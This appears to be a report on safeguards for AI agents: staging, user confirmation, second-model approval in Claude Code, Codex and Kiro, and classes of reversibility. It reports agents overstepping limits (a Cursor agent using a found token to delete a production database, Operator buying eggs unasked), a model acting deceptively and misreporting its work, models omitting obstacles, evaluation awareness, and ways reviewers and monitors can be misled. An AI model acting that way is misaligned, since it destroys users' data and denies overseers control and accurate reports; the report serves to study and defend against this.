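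Users can still lose data at the release step. If the agent has renamed a column and the user does not confirm the rename when prompted, Replit drops the column's data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, so users are much better protected than Lemkin was, but they have to understand the warning. The protection also covers only databases that Replit manages. Some apps connect to an outside database with a stored key, and an agent that can use the key may be able to change live data directly.

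### PocketOS: a staging task with a key to production

PocketOS, the car-rental software company mentioned earlier, had a separate staging environment. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task there when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which founder Jer Crane published the day after the accident, the agent searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a deletion request to Railway, which hosted the database. The request took nine seconds and deleted a production volume.

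PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the services an agent calls have to enforce the limits. The case supports this, because the rule did not stop the agent, and a token without access to production would have, however the agent read the request. Ji and colleagues attribute the accident to an instruction that did not enforce the limits of the task, and a more precise request might also have helped.

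Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to vanish too. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars at businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as both Crane and Railway confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

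Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but admitted that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and steered users towards too much access. Both had reputations to protect, but they agree on what matters most here, which is that the token gave access to production and that Railway's programming interface, through which software sends it commands, carried out the deletion at once.

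Railway's dashboard was much safer because it kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours and let customers review a batch of changes before deploying it. The agent never used the dashboard, so neither safeguard applied. Another customer lost a volume the same way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread about that deletion on Railway's support forum, an employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard.

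Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. This is a form of rollback rather than staging, because an agent with the same token could still order the deletion by itself, and the owner would then have two days to cancel it. Railway's own agent uses staging and holds every destructive operation for the user to review. For outside agents, Railway now recommends a connection that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

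The two accidents had different technical causes. Replit's agent used the same data for testing and live operation, so it could reach live data without leaving a staging environment. The agent at PocketOS left its staging environment with a key it found in a file. Written instructions forbade both actions, but nothing outside the model enforced them. Staging protects only when the agent lacks the means to leave it, so the credentials the agent can reach matter more than the environment's name. GitHub enforces Copilot's restriction to its own branches, but Devin customers have to set up an equivalent restriction themselves. On npm, a maintainer can give an agent a stage-only token but leave an older token in a configuration file on the same computer. If the older token bypasses two-factor authentication, the agent can use it to publish directly.

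## The case for asking the user before a purchase or a message

Web agents seldom have an equivalent of a coding agent's branches and previews, because few shops offer a test site where orders have no effect. But an agent can fill a basket without buying anything, or save an email as a draft without sending it, so web agents mostly ask the user just before placing the order or sending the email.

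The question is also easier to answer than most that agents ask. A user has to know what a shell command does to approve it, but they can approve an order by checking the item, the price and the delivery address. They also know better than any other reviewer whether the item is the one they wanted.

Stopping at the last click doesn't always keep the user's data private. Some websites record what visitors type before they submit it, so an agent can give away a phone number while filling in a form. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, its 2025 successor to Operator, on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data. The agent passed all eight, but that is a very small test.

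### OpenAI's policy from Operator to GPT-6

OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 with three protections. The agent had to ask the user before the final step, OpenAI had trained it to refuse high-risk tasks, and OpenAI monitored its activity for threats.

ChatGPT agent kept this arrangement in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asks before it finalises actions that "affect the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user can review what the agent has prepared, then correct or redirect it. On sensitive sites, such as an email or bank account where the user had logged in, OpenAI also turned on "Watch Mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This supervision is demanding and saves the user little time, because the agent stops when they walk away.

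OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some tasks, including gambling, buying regulated goods and transferring money between accounts. In tests of high-stakes financial tasks, the agent refused 89% of the time, down from 98% for the later version of Operator. In a separate test, it always asked the user before completing a financial transaction. The two tests used different tasks, but the lower refusal rate suggests that an agent trained to refuse a task should also need the user's confirmation, in case it fails to refuse.

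The agent also had a terminal, which might have let it bypass the browser. At launch, OpenAI restricted the terminal's network access to downloading images and certain datasets, so the agent could not submit an order that way even if the model decided to.

By July 2026, OpenAI had split its rules into a platform policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that outside developers can adjust (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI supplies the confirmation policy in ChatGPT, but a company that builds a purchasing tool for its staff might let the agent place orders under $50 without asking. Because the confirmation policy is part of the prompt, OpenAI can also change it quickly when a problem comes up, without retraining the model. However, two apps built on the same model may ask about different things, and their users may not know which policy the developer chose.

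Acting without permission can now stop a model's release. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model acted deceptively, took actions without the user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards for scope, authorisation and transparent reporting.

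Other companies chose similar stopping points in 2025. When Anthropic began testing Claude in the Chrome browser that August, the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. In December, Google described a Chrome agent that would pause before purchases, payments and messages to get permission or have the user take the final step. Leaving the final step to the user is stricter than asking, because the user has to open the checkout page and may notice something the agent's question left out.

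### How often the agents ask

The newest figures suggest that OpenAI's agents rarely buy or send things without permission, even on tasks designed to confuse them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that both performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agentic work. The detailed September results for GPT-6 Astra are therefore probably still a fair guide to the newer models.

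OpenAI tested its models for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on tasks in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks were deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The table shows the share of cases with an unauthorised result.

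| Model | Transactions, without the policy | Transactions, with the policy | External messages, without the policy | External messages, with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy reduced unauthorised transactions about as much as moving to a new generation of model did. GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy made them in 7.4% of cases, compared with 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra without it. With the policy, Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Terra, an older and cheaper model.

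Messages show a different pattern, with GPT-6 Astra sending far fewer unauthorised ones without the policy than any of the older models did with it. A payment may be easier to recognise from a written rule, because most checkouts have a button that takes the money, whereas an agent writing to a colleague has to judge whether that person should receive the information. The policy also did not reduce data leaks by GPT-6 Astra, which happened in 4.3% of cases without it and 4.5% with it.

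OpenAI has an older and narrower test, which measures how often a model asks the user for confirmation when it should. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmation. These scores have hardly changed over several generations. GPT-5.2 scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, and ChatGPT agent scored 91% on its general test in 2025. OpenAI thought the 91% was too low because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. Similar errors may explain some of the remaining gap.

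GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user in 98% of the financial cases but still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the harder ones. It probably asks when a decision is clearly still open, but it can mistake an ambiguous instruction for the user's agreement.

An agent can also get a high confirmation score by asking too often. If it asked before every click, it would score a perfect 1.00 for asking when it should, but nobody would want to use it. Judging a confirmation policy also requires counting the unnecessary questions it produces, which the confirmation scores leave out.

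What the agent tells the user when it asks also matters. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If they do the same when asking for approval, a user might agree to a hotel booking without learning that the agent could not open the cancellation terms.

### The $31 eggs

The best-known case of an agent buying something without asking occurred in February 2025, within weeks of Operator's launch. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler wanted a price comparison and asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator ordered eggs through his connected account on Instacart, a grocery service, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had not followed its own safeguard, which required the user's confirmation before a purchase.

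The loss was small, but Operator made two mistakes. It treated a request to find something as a request to buy it, and it didn't ask for confirmation, which would have exposed the misunderstanding. Confirmation is supposed to be a separate check on the agent's understanding of the task. Here the same model was responsible for interpreting the request and for asking the user to confirm, so one misreading may have caused both mistakes.

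### What 0.98 means over 10,000 purchases

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on OpenAI's test of financial transactions. At that rate, an agent facing 10,000 similar cases would complete about 200 purchases without asking. Because the score is rounded, the number could be anywhere from 150 to 250.

That figure is a poor prediction of ordinary use. Many real requests state clearly what the user wants, and a user who has said "order the same coffee as last month" may not mind if the agent buys it without asking. The real figure could also be worse, because shops redesign their checkouts and a long session gives an agent more chances to overlook a limit. Models can also behave differently if a task looks like a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic.

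A purchase made without asking may also be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent chooses the wrong item, price or address 3% of the time, and that users who see a confirmation catch half of these errors. The 200 purchases made without asking would then include 6 mistakes, and users would miss 147 of the 294 mistakes in the other 9,800, for a total of 153 uncaught mistakes. If the agent always asked, the total would be 150. If it still skipped the 200 confirmations but users caught 60% of the errors they saw, perhaps because the price and address were in larger type, the total would be about 124.

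On these assumptions, improving the questions helps more than asking more often. But the calculation treats the two kinds of failure as unrelated, and the example of the eggs suggests they are related. If half of the 200 unasked purchases were mistakes, they would make up 100 of the 247 errors that got through, and an agent that always asked would prevent about 50 of them.

Asking also takes users' time. At 20 seconds each, 9,800 confirmations would take about 54 hours and prevent 147 wrong purchases, or roughly 22 minutes per wrong purchase prevented. That is worthwhile for a flight but not for a box of teabags, so a sensible policy would consider the price and how easily the buyer can get a refund. It should also account for habit, since people who confirm every box of teabags may stop reading the confirmations before one for a flight appears.

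### Consent before the user leaves

Asking the user to confirm at the last step works badly for an agent that runs all day. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser, handle recurring work, and follow up by email, text message and Slack. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what the agents can do on their own. Users therefore give much of their consent before the agent knows exactly what it will buy or whom it will write to.

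OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots and gave it higher priority in the software than Codex's policy has. Early testing had found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI reports that changes to the policy fixed these weaknesses in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission and to work entirely on its own. So dots apparently still ask for confirmation in some cases despite such an instruction.

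Advance permission can also go out of date. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks where something changed partway through, such as the user withdrawing permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 where the permission explicitly changed. The other four were ambiguous.

Agents had more trouble staying within scope when one task followed another and the limits changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches of scope in 8.6% of samples with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. These were fairly mild, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, and OpenAI saw no severe ones. Still, the results are a reason to tie a permission to one task and let it expire, instead of relying on the agent to work out when it no longer applies.

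Payment schemes can put such limits in a form that software outside the model can check. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard and PayPal. When the user is present, they sign a "cart mandate", a digital record of the exact items and price. When they expect to be away, they can sign an "intent mandate" in advance, which describes what they want and can restrict the price, the sellers and the time. Even then, the early specification required the agent by default to get the user's approval for the final basket. The agent could skip this step only if the user had signed the mandate and turned the requirement off.

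Suppose a user signs a mandate for running shoes at up to $120, from either of two shops, before Friday. If the payment system enforces these limits, the agent cannot spend $400 or buy from a fraudulent shop, however badly it misreads the request. It can still buy the wrong size, because the user approved only a description, and nobody checks what the description leaves out. If the agent had to ask for confirmation before buying, the user could check the particular pair of shoes. The limits reduce the harm a mistake can do without making one less likely. The signed record also gives the bank and the shop evidence of what the user agreed to, which should help in a dispute.

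Messages are harder to limit in this way. A user can restrict the recipients or allow only replies that confirm an appointment, but can't cap the damage from an email the way a $120 limit caps spending. A user could safely give an agent a monthly budget for printer paper long before giving it general permission to write to customers. This is a fairly strong argument for having agents ask before they send messages, even where a mandate lets them make purchases without asking.

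### When the law lets a buyer correct a mistake

Some laws already require a chance to catch errors before an automated purchase. The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 obliges online sellers to let consumers find and correct input errors before ordering. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's automated system cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. To cancel, they must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it.

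These rules fit a person at a keyboard better than a person with an agent. The American rule covers an error made by the individual, which may not include an error by the individual's own software. Most shops also show a review page before payment. An agent that clicks straight through that page has arguably had its opportunity to correct the order, even though its user never saw the page. The same act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions, so the user may well have to pay. An agent that stops at the review page and shows it to the user gives them the chance to correct the order that the law assumes they had.

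## The case for letting a second model approve risky actions

A shopper answers one question per order, but a programmer who approves an agent's commands one at a time may face hundreds in a day. Nearly all of them are harmless, such as running a test or downloading a library. The argument for automated review is that nobody can judge that many requests carefully, so a second model should do it, with the sole job of letting harmless actions through and stopping the few risky ones.

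Users' habits give some support to letting a second model approve risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they do push back when they have something worth judging. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a 97.1% approval rate over one week for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. But a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped paying attention, since OpenAI's reviewing model isn't subject to fatigue and also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

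Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, as did 13.4% of Kiro's sessions in the week Giri and Raina studied. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered every command for a programming language such as Python, which allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. So for many people, the realistic alternative to review by a model is no review.

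Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. OpenAI trains the agent to finish the user's task, so the agent may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer isn't trying to finish that task, and OpenAI can test and revise the approval policy separately. When Operator ordered eggs, a second model reviewing the order could have noticed that nobody had asked for a purchase.

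A model's review is also cheap. In the earlier calculation, a human review cost $10, too much for a price change that the company could mostly roll back. Suppose a model's review costs 2 cents and its wrongful blocks add another 5 cents on average. Even if it catches only one error in ten, it prevents an expected $1 of lasting harm for 7 cents. But the catch rate depends on the kind of mistake, and a model that looks for leaked secrets and deleted data will probably approve the $19 price.

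### How auto mode works

When auto mode launched, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode leaves most of those decisions to a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. By November, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Unattended runs started by a script begin in Manual mode, and Claude Code then refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for that approval.

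The new default may not reach the users whose habits make the strongest case for it. Anyone who had already chosen another starting mode keeps it, though Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch. Users who always start with the checks off can therefore continue to do so, but those who read every prompt and never changed their settings now have to turn the prompts back on. People with very broad rules gain some protection because auto mode doesn't apply those rules.

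Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, lets the command run.
2. It approves most file reading, and edits to files in the working directory, apart from certain protected files.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason, usually the name of a rule, and can look for a safer way or ask the user.

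In the requests that Claude Code sends, the classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions. This keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly, but it also leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if the correct price is in a spreadsheet that the agent opened, the classifier doesn't see it.

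The classifier's own rules have four tiers:

- **Unconditional blocks** apply whatever the user has asked for. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination.
- **Ordinary blocks** cover risky actions that a user might really want, such as a production deployment.
- **Exceptions** let through particular actions that an ordinary block would stop.
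- **Explicit intent** lifts the remaining ordinary blocks when the user's message describes the exact action.

In Anthropic's example of explicit intent, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers one action. Users can also forbid actions in the conversation, and the classifier will block a push after a user writes "don't push". However, it rereads the conversation at each check, so the block may be lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long session. A deny rule in the settings is more reliable. Companies need deny rules too, because a developer's own exception can override an ordinary block that the company added.

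After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. If the classifier blocked 1% of actions at random, it would take about 2,000 reviewed actions to reach twenty blocks, and the chance that any three consecutive actions would all be blocked would be one in a million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a systematic problem. Claude may be trying different routes to the same forbidden result, or the classifier may lack information about the company's systems. Anthropic considers the second cause the usual one. In a run with no user to ask, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working.

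### What auto mode does with a push or a deployment

| Action | Auto mode's default |
|---|---|
| Push to the default branch of the current repository | Allows it, after checking the content |
| Open a pull request | Allows it if it fits the request; blocks one to another repository unless the user named that repository |
| Force push | Blocks it unless the user names the action and the branch |
| Deploy to production | Blocks it unless the user specifically asks |
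| Push to a public repository | Allows the project's own work; blocks secrets, personal data and unrelated confidential material |

For code, auto mode has moved away from staging since its launch. Willison published the launch rules, which blocked direct pushes to the main branch because that "bypasses pull request review". According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier has allowed ordinary pushes to nearly any branch of the current repository since version 2.1.211, which also removed an entry that treated `main` and `master` as protected.

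Auto mode still blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, and from approving its own pull requests. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for direct pushes, since merging an unapproved pull request and pushing directly both put unreviewed code on the shared branch.

The rule for public repositories works only if the classifier identifies the repository as public. The classifier treats a repository as private unless the host and name, or something it can read in the conversation, indicate otherwise. It therefore helps to state in the project's instructions that a repository is public.

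The most specific rule for messages covers sensitive details that the user has not authorised sharing with the recipient. The pricing email contains none, so the classifier would have to rely on its general aim of blocking anything that "escalates beyond your request" and decide whether "tell customers" covered sending the email.

Auto mode seems best suited to actions where the danger is visible in the command. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. Anthropic reports that its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did in a controlled test. It also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though this may partly reflect who chose to adopt it.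 Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Codex starts with the network off

On a user's own computer, Codex runs commands in a sandbox that has no network access by default. Pushing to any branch requires the network, so it needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox also makes the `.git` folder read-only. Git normally keeps a repository's history there, so even a local commit should need approval.

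This starting point can cover actions that a list of dangerous ones might miss. A command that deploys a site or uploads a file needs the network, so Codex has to request approval even if nobody at OpenAI thought of that particular command. Claude Code has a sandbox too, but auto mode can run without it, and the classifier then has to detect the danger on its own. Codex's protection is weaker for connected apps. An email app, for example, doesn't send mail through a shell command, so Codex relies partly on how each tool's maker has labelled the tool's side effects.

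The user can answer Codex's approval requests or leave them to a second model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the relevant actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can occasionally look up missing facts. It may approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, but high-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and OpenAI's policy denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

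After a denial, the agent must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. A second model reviews the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex finds a safer way forward after 4 of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other 3. The user therefore answers 3 requests instead of 720. At 20 seconds each, answering all 720 would have taken four hours.

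The snapshot measures how often the user was interrupted, but not how safe the reviewer's decisions were. Some of the 713 approvals and 7 denials may have been wrong. The sandbox also prevented more interruptions than the reviewer did, since 93% of the actions needed no approval from anyone.

Until at least September 2026, OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer. *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users had to enable "Approve for me", another name for Auto-review, before it appeared in the menu. In May, OpenAI (2026) described a different setup for its own staff, with Auto-review turned on and network access limited to expected destinations.

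Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default", but they also describe its limits. The reviewer considers only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues do not claim that it protects against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### Settings in other coding agents

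Kiro added a reviewing model on 10 November. When "Approve for me" is on, the model reviews actions that the user's rules don't cover. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and refers uncertain cases to the user. Referring these cases to the user seems sensible, because the user may know whether a command will touch live data.

| Product | Date of settings | Who approves by default | Push | Production deployment |
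|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | November 2026 | A second model | Runs without a prompt on most branches | Blocked unless the user specifically asks |
| Codex, on the user's computer | September 2026 | The user | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Kiro | November 2026 | Probably the user | Probably needs approval | Probably needs approval |
| Copilot cloud agent | March 2026 | A person | Runs without a prompt, but only to `copilot/` branches | Workflows on its branches wait for a person's approval |

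The entries for Kiro are inferences from its earlier behaviour, when it asked before running tests or editing files.

A second model can also take over the release step. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot would assess whether each pull request it reviews is ready to approve. This assessment does not count towards a repository's merge requirements. An administrator can also let Copilot give actual approvals, but this is off by default. If such an approval satisfies the merge requirements, one model could write a change and another could clear it for merging. The change would still go through a pull request, but a person would no longer have to read it.

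### When a push to main is a release

Suppose the company with the pricing page keeps its billing program and its website in separate repositories. A person releases a new version of the billing program from the main branch every Friday, while the website's host puts every change to main live within minutes. An agent in auto mode finishes a task in each repository and pushes to main. Auto mode allows both pushes, so the same default stages the billing change until Friday and publishes the website change to customers at once. If the agent typed $19 in both places, colleagues have days to find the error in the billing program and perhaps two minutes to find it on the website.

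Auto mode's block on production deployments may not help here. Anthropic withholds the usual push permission from non-default branches whose names suggest a release, such as `production` or `gh-pages`, and has the classifier judge those pushes separately. A main branch that feeds a live site therefore doesn't get the extra scrutiny that a branch called `production` gets even if nothing deploys from it. The classifier still checks the content of a push to main and would block a change that leaked secrets during deployment or made the deployment expose more than before, but a wrong price does neither.

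The company could explain in the project's instructions, which the classifier reads, that pushing to main updates the live site. The classifier's settings also have an entry for deployment targets, which is empty by default. These steps may not be enough, because Anthropic makes an exception for pushes to the default branch, and exceptions override ordinary blocks. An ask rule for pushes is more reliable because it makes Claude Code prompt the user even in auto mode.

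Branch protection on the code host is an even stronger safeguard. If the host accepts only reviewed pull requests on main, Claude has to open one, and auto mode blocks Claude from merging it until a person approves. The website would then have staging by default, but every small correction would need a review.

Codex would request approval for both pushes. A user who knows that the website deploys from main can refuse that push, but the request may not mention that customers will see the result. Under Auto-review, the second model could look up the deployment settings if they are in the repository. But its policy focuses on leaked data, stolen credentials, weakened security and destruction, so it would probably approve an ordinary change to a web page.

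Publishing the website change immediately may still be the right choice, as it was with the earlier figures. But the company should make that choice knowingly, and a default that treats both repositories alike makes the choice easy to miss. Before its first push to a repository, an agent could check whether pushing to the main branch triggers a deployment, and ask the user if the files don't make this clear. That would add at most one question per repository, and the user is likely to know the answer.

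## What can be undone after an agent has acted

The case for publishing directly depends on being able to undo mistakes. If the company with the pricing page can restore everything, the manager loses little by finding the $19 after publication, and reviewing the change beforehand is mostly wasted effort.

Interface designers argued for letting users undo actions rather than confirm them long before agents existed. In List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Aza Raskin points out that people click "OK" on a warning out of habit, without thinking about the question, and that a louder warning only makes them click faster. An undo command still helps after they have made the mistake. His model is Gmail, which deletes a message at once and offers a link to bring it back. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, agrees that programs ask for confirmation so often that nobody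 pays attention. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to agents. They argue that people find it much easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would produce it, so an agent should often act first and let the user check later.

Raskin's examples are mostly about people deleting their own things. Outward actions affect other people, and some of Raskin's readers saw that this complicates undo. One described a shared text editor in which somebody deletes a colleague's paragraph and a third person types in the gap. It isn't obvious what "undo" should do then.

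After an agent has acted, a company can remedy the action through restoration or compensation. Restoration returns things to their earlier state, such as by putting the old price back on a web page. Compensation leaves the action in place and makes up for it, such as with a refund. Neither can reverse the disclosure of information to outsiders. If an agent publishes a customer list, the company can take it off its website, but anyone who
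 copied the list may still have it.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses these distinctions to sort agents' tools into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | What happens after a mistake | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
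| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget the user approved earlier |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

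1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, such as a version history or a copy made just before the action.
2. Whoever acted can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS failed the second condition, because it needed Railway to recover the deleted database. The third condition is the strictest. Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. That seems to put the wedding page with the wrong start time in the same class as a hospital's leaked patient notes, although the wrong time does far less harm.

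The classes do not measure how bad a mistake is, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. In the earlier calculation, *r* was the recoverable share of the harm, and an R4 action can still have a high *r*. A product that staged every R4 action would therefore hold back many harmless pages.

### How well the classes work

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside services. They judged that 333 of the tools only read data. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. By this count, most tools that change anything don't allow exact restoration, but the count doesn't measure how often agents use each tool.

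The evidence for these labels is weak. The pair drafted them with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Sufi left two unrated. Of the other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Sufi kept 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample but just 1 of the 31 R1 labels. One co-author's review cannot settle which ratings are right, but a product that let R1 actions run freely would rely on the labels that the review confirmed least often.

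Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required approval. The plain rule requires it before any action that writes. Their session-aware rule adds that once the agent has read data in a session, any call that could carry information out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This could catch the tax-credit trick described earlier, which leaks data through a web address.

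In 29 of the recorded runs, an attack succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The session-aware rule would have triggered a confirmation request before all 29 of those actions, and the plain rule before 18. The 11 extra attacks depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure. When web visits were counted as ordinary reading, the session-aware rule's total fell to 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, the session-aware rule would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the plain rule.

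The extra confirmation requests also matter more than those totals suggest. In 1,112 of the ordinary runs, the agent was doing customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the two rules triggered requests equally often. All 11 extra attacks came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace. In the 21 ordinary runs there, the session-aware rule triggered 47 requests and the plain rule 34, an increase of 38%. The protection may justify the extra requests, but someone whose agent browses all day would notice them. The recordings also come from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tried the rule on a live agent.

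### Seven hard cases

A **code commit**, which records a set of changes in a project's history, comes closest to being fully reversible as long as it stays in the workspace. Waghmare and Sufi undid ordinary commits with a standard Git command, which restored the earlier files and branch. In the middle of a merge, however, the same command lost Git's markers for a merge in progress. And if a colleague had since added another commit, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this.

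A **deployment with a database migration** changes the structure of the stored data along with the program. The host may be able to restore the old program in minutes, but that program was written for the old structure, and customers may have since entered data that doesn't fit it. Waghmare and Sufi did not test a whole deployment, but their database tests show part of the problem. Each update took effect before the tool returned, so a later rollback command could not cancel it. They could reverse the update only because they had saved the earlier values. A team that saves the existing data before a migration and tests restoring it might keep the deployment in R2, but without a copy the deployment could easily be R4.

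A **deleted table** is harder still to restore once people have started using a replacement. Suppose an agent deletes a table of bookings, and staff set up a new one and enter a day's bookings before anyone finds the backup. Restoring the backup over the new table brings back the old bookings but erases the new ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested the reverse case, in which an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo step deleted the table and the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have reported success.

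Undoing an agent's changes worked better with text files. Restoring a saved copy always erased a colleague's later edit, but a three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's if the two were in separate paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. Undoing changes to a database needs similar care, and often a person who knows which entries matter.

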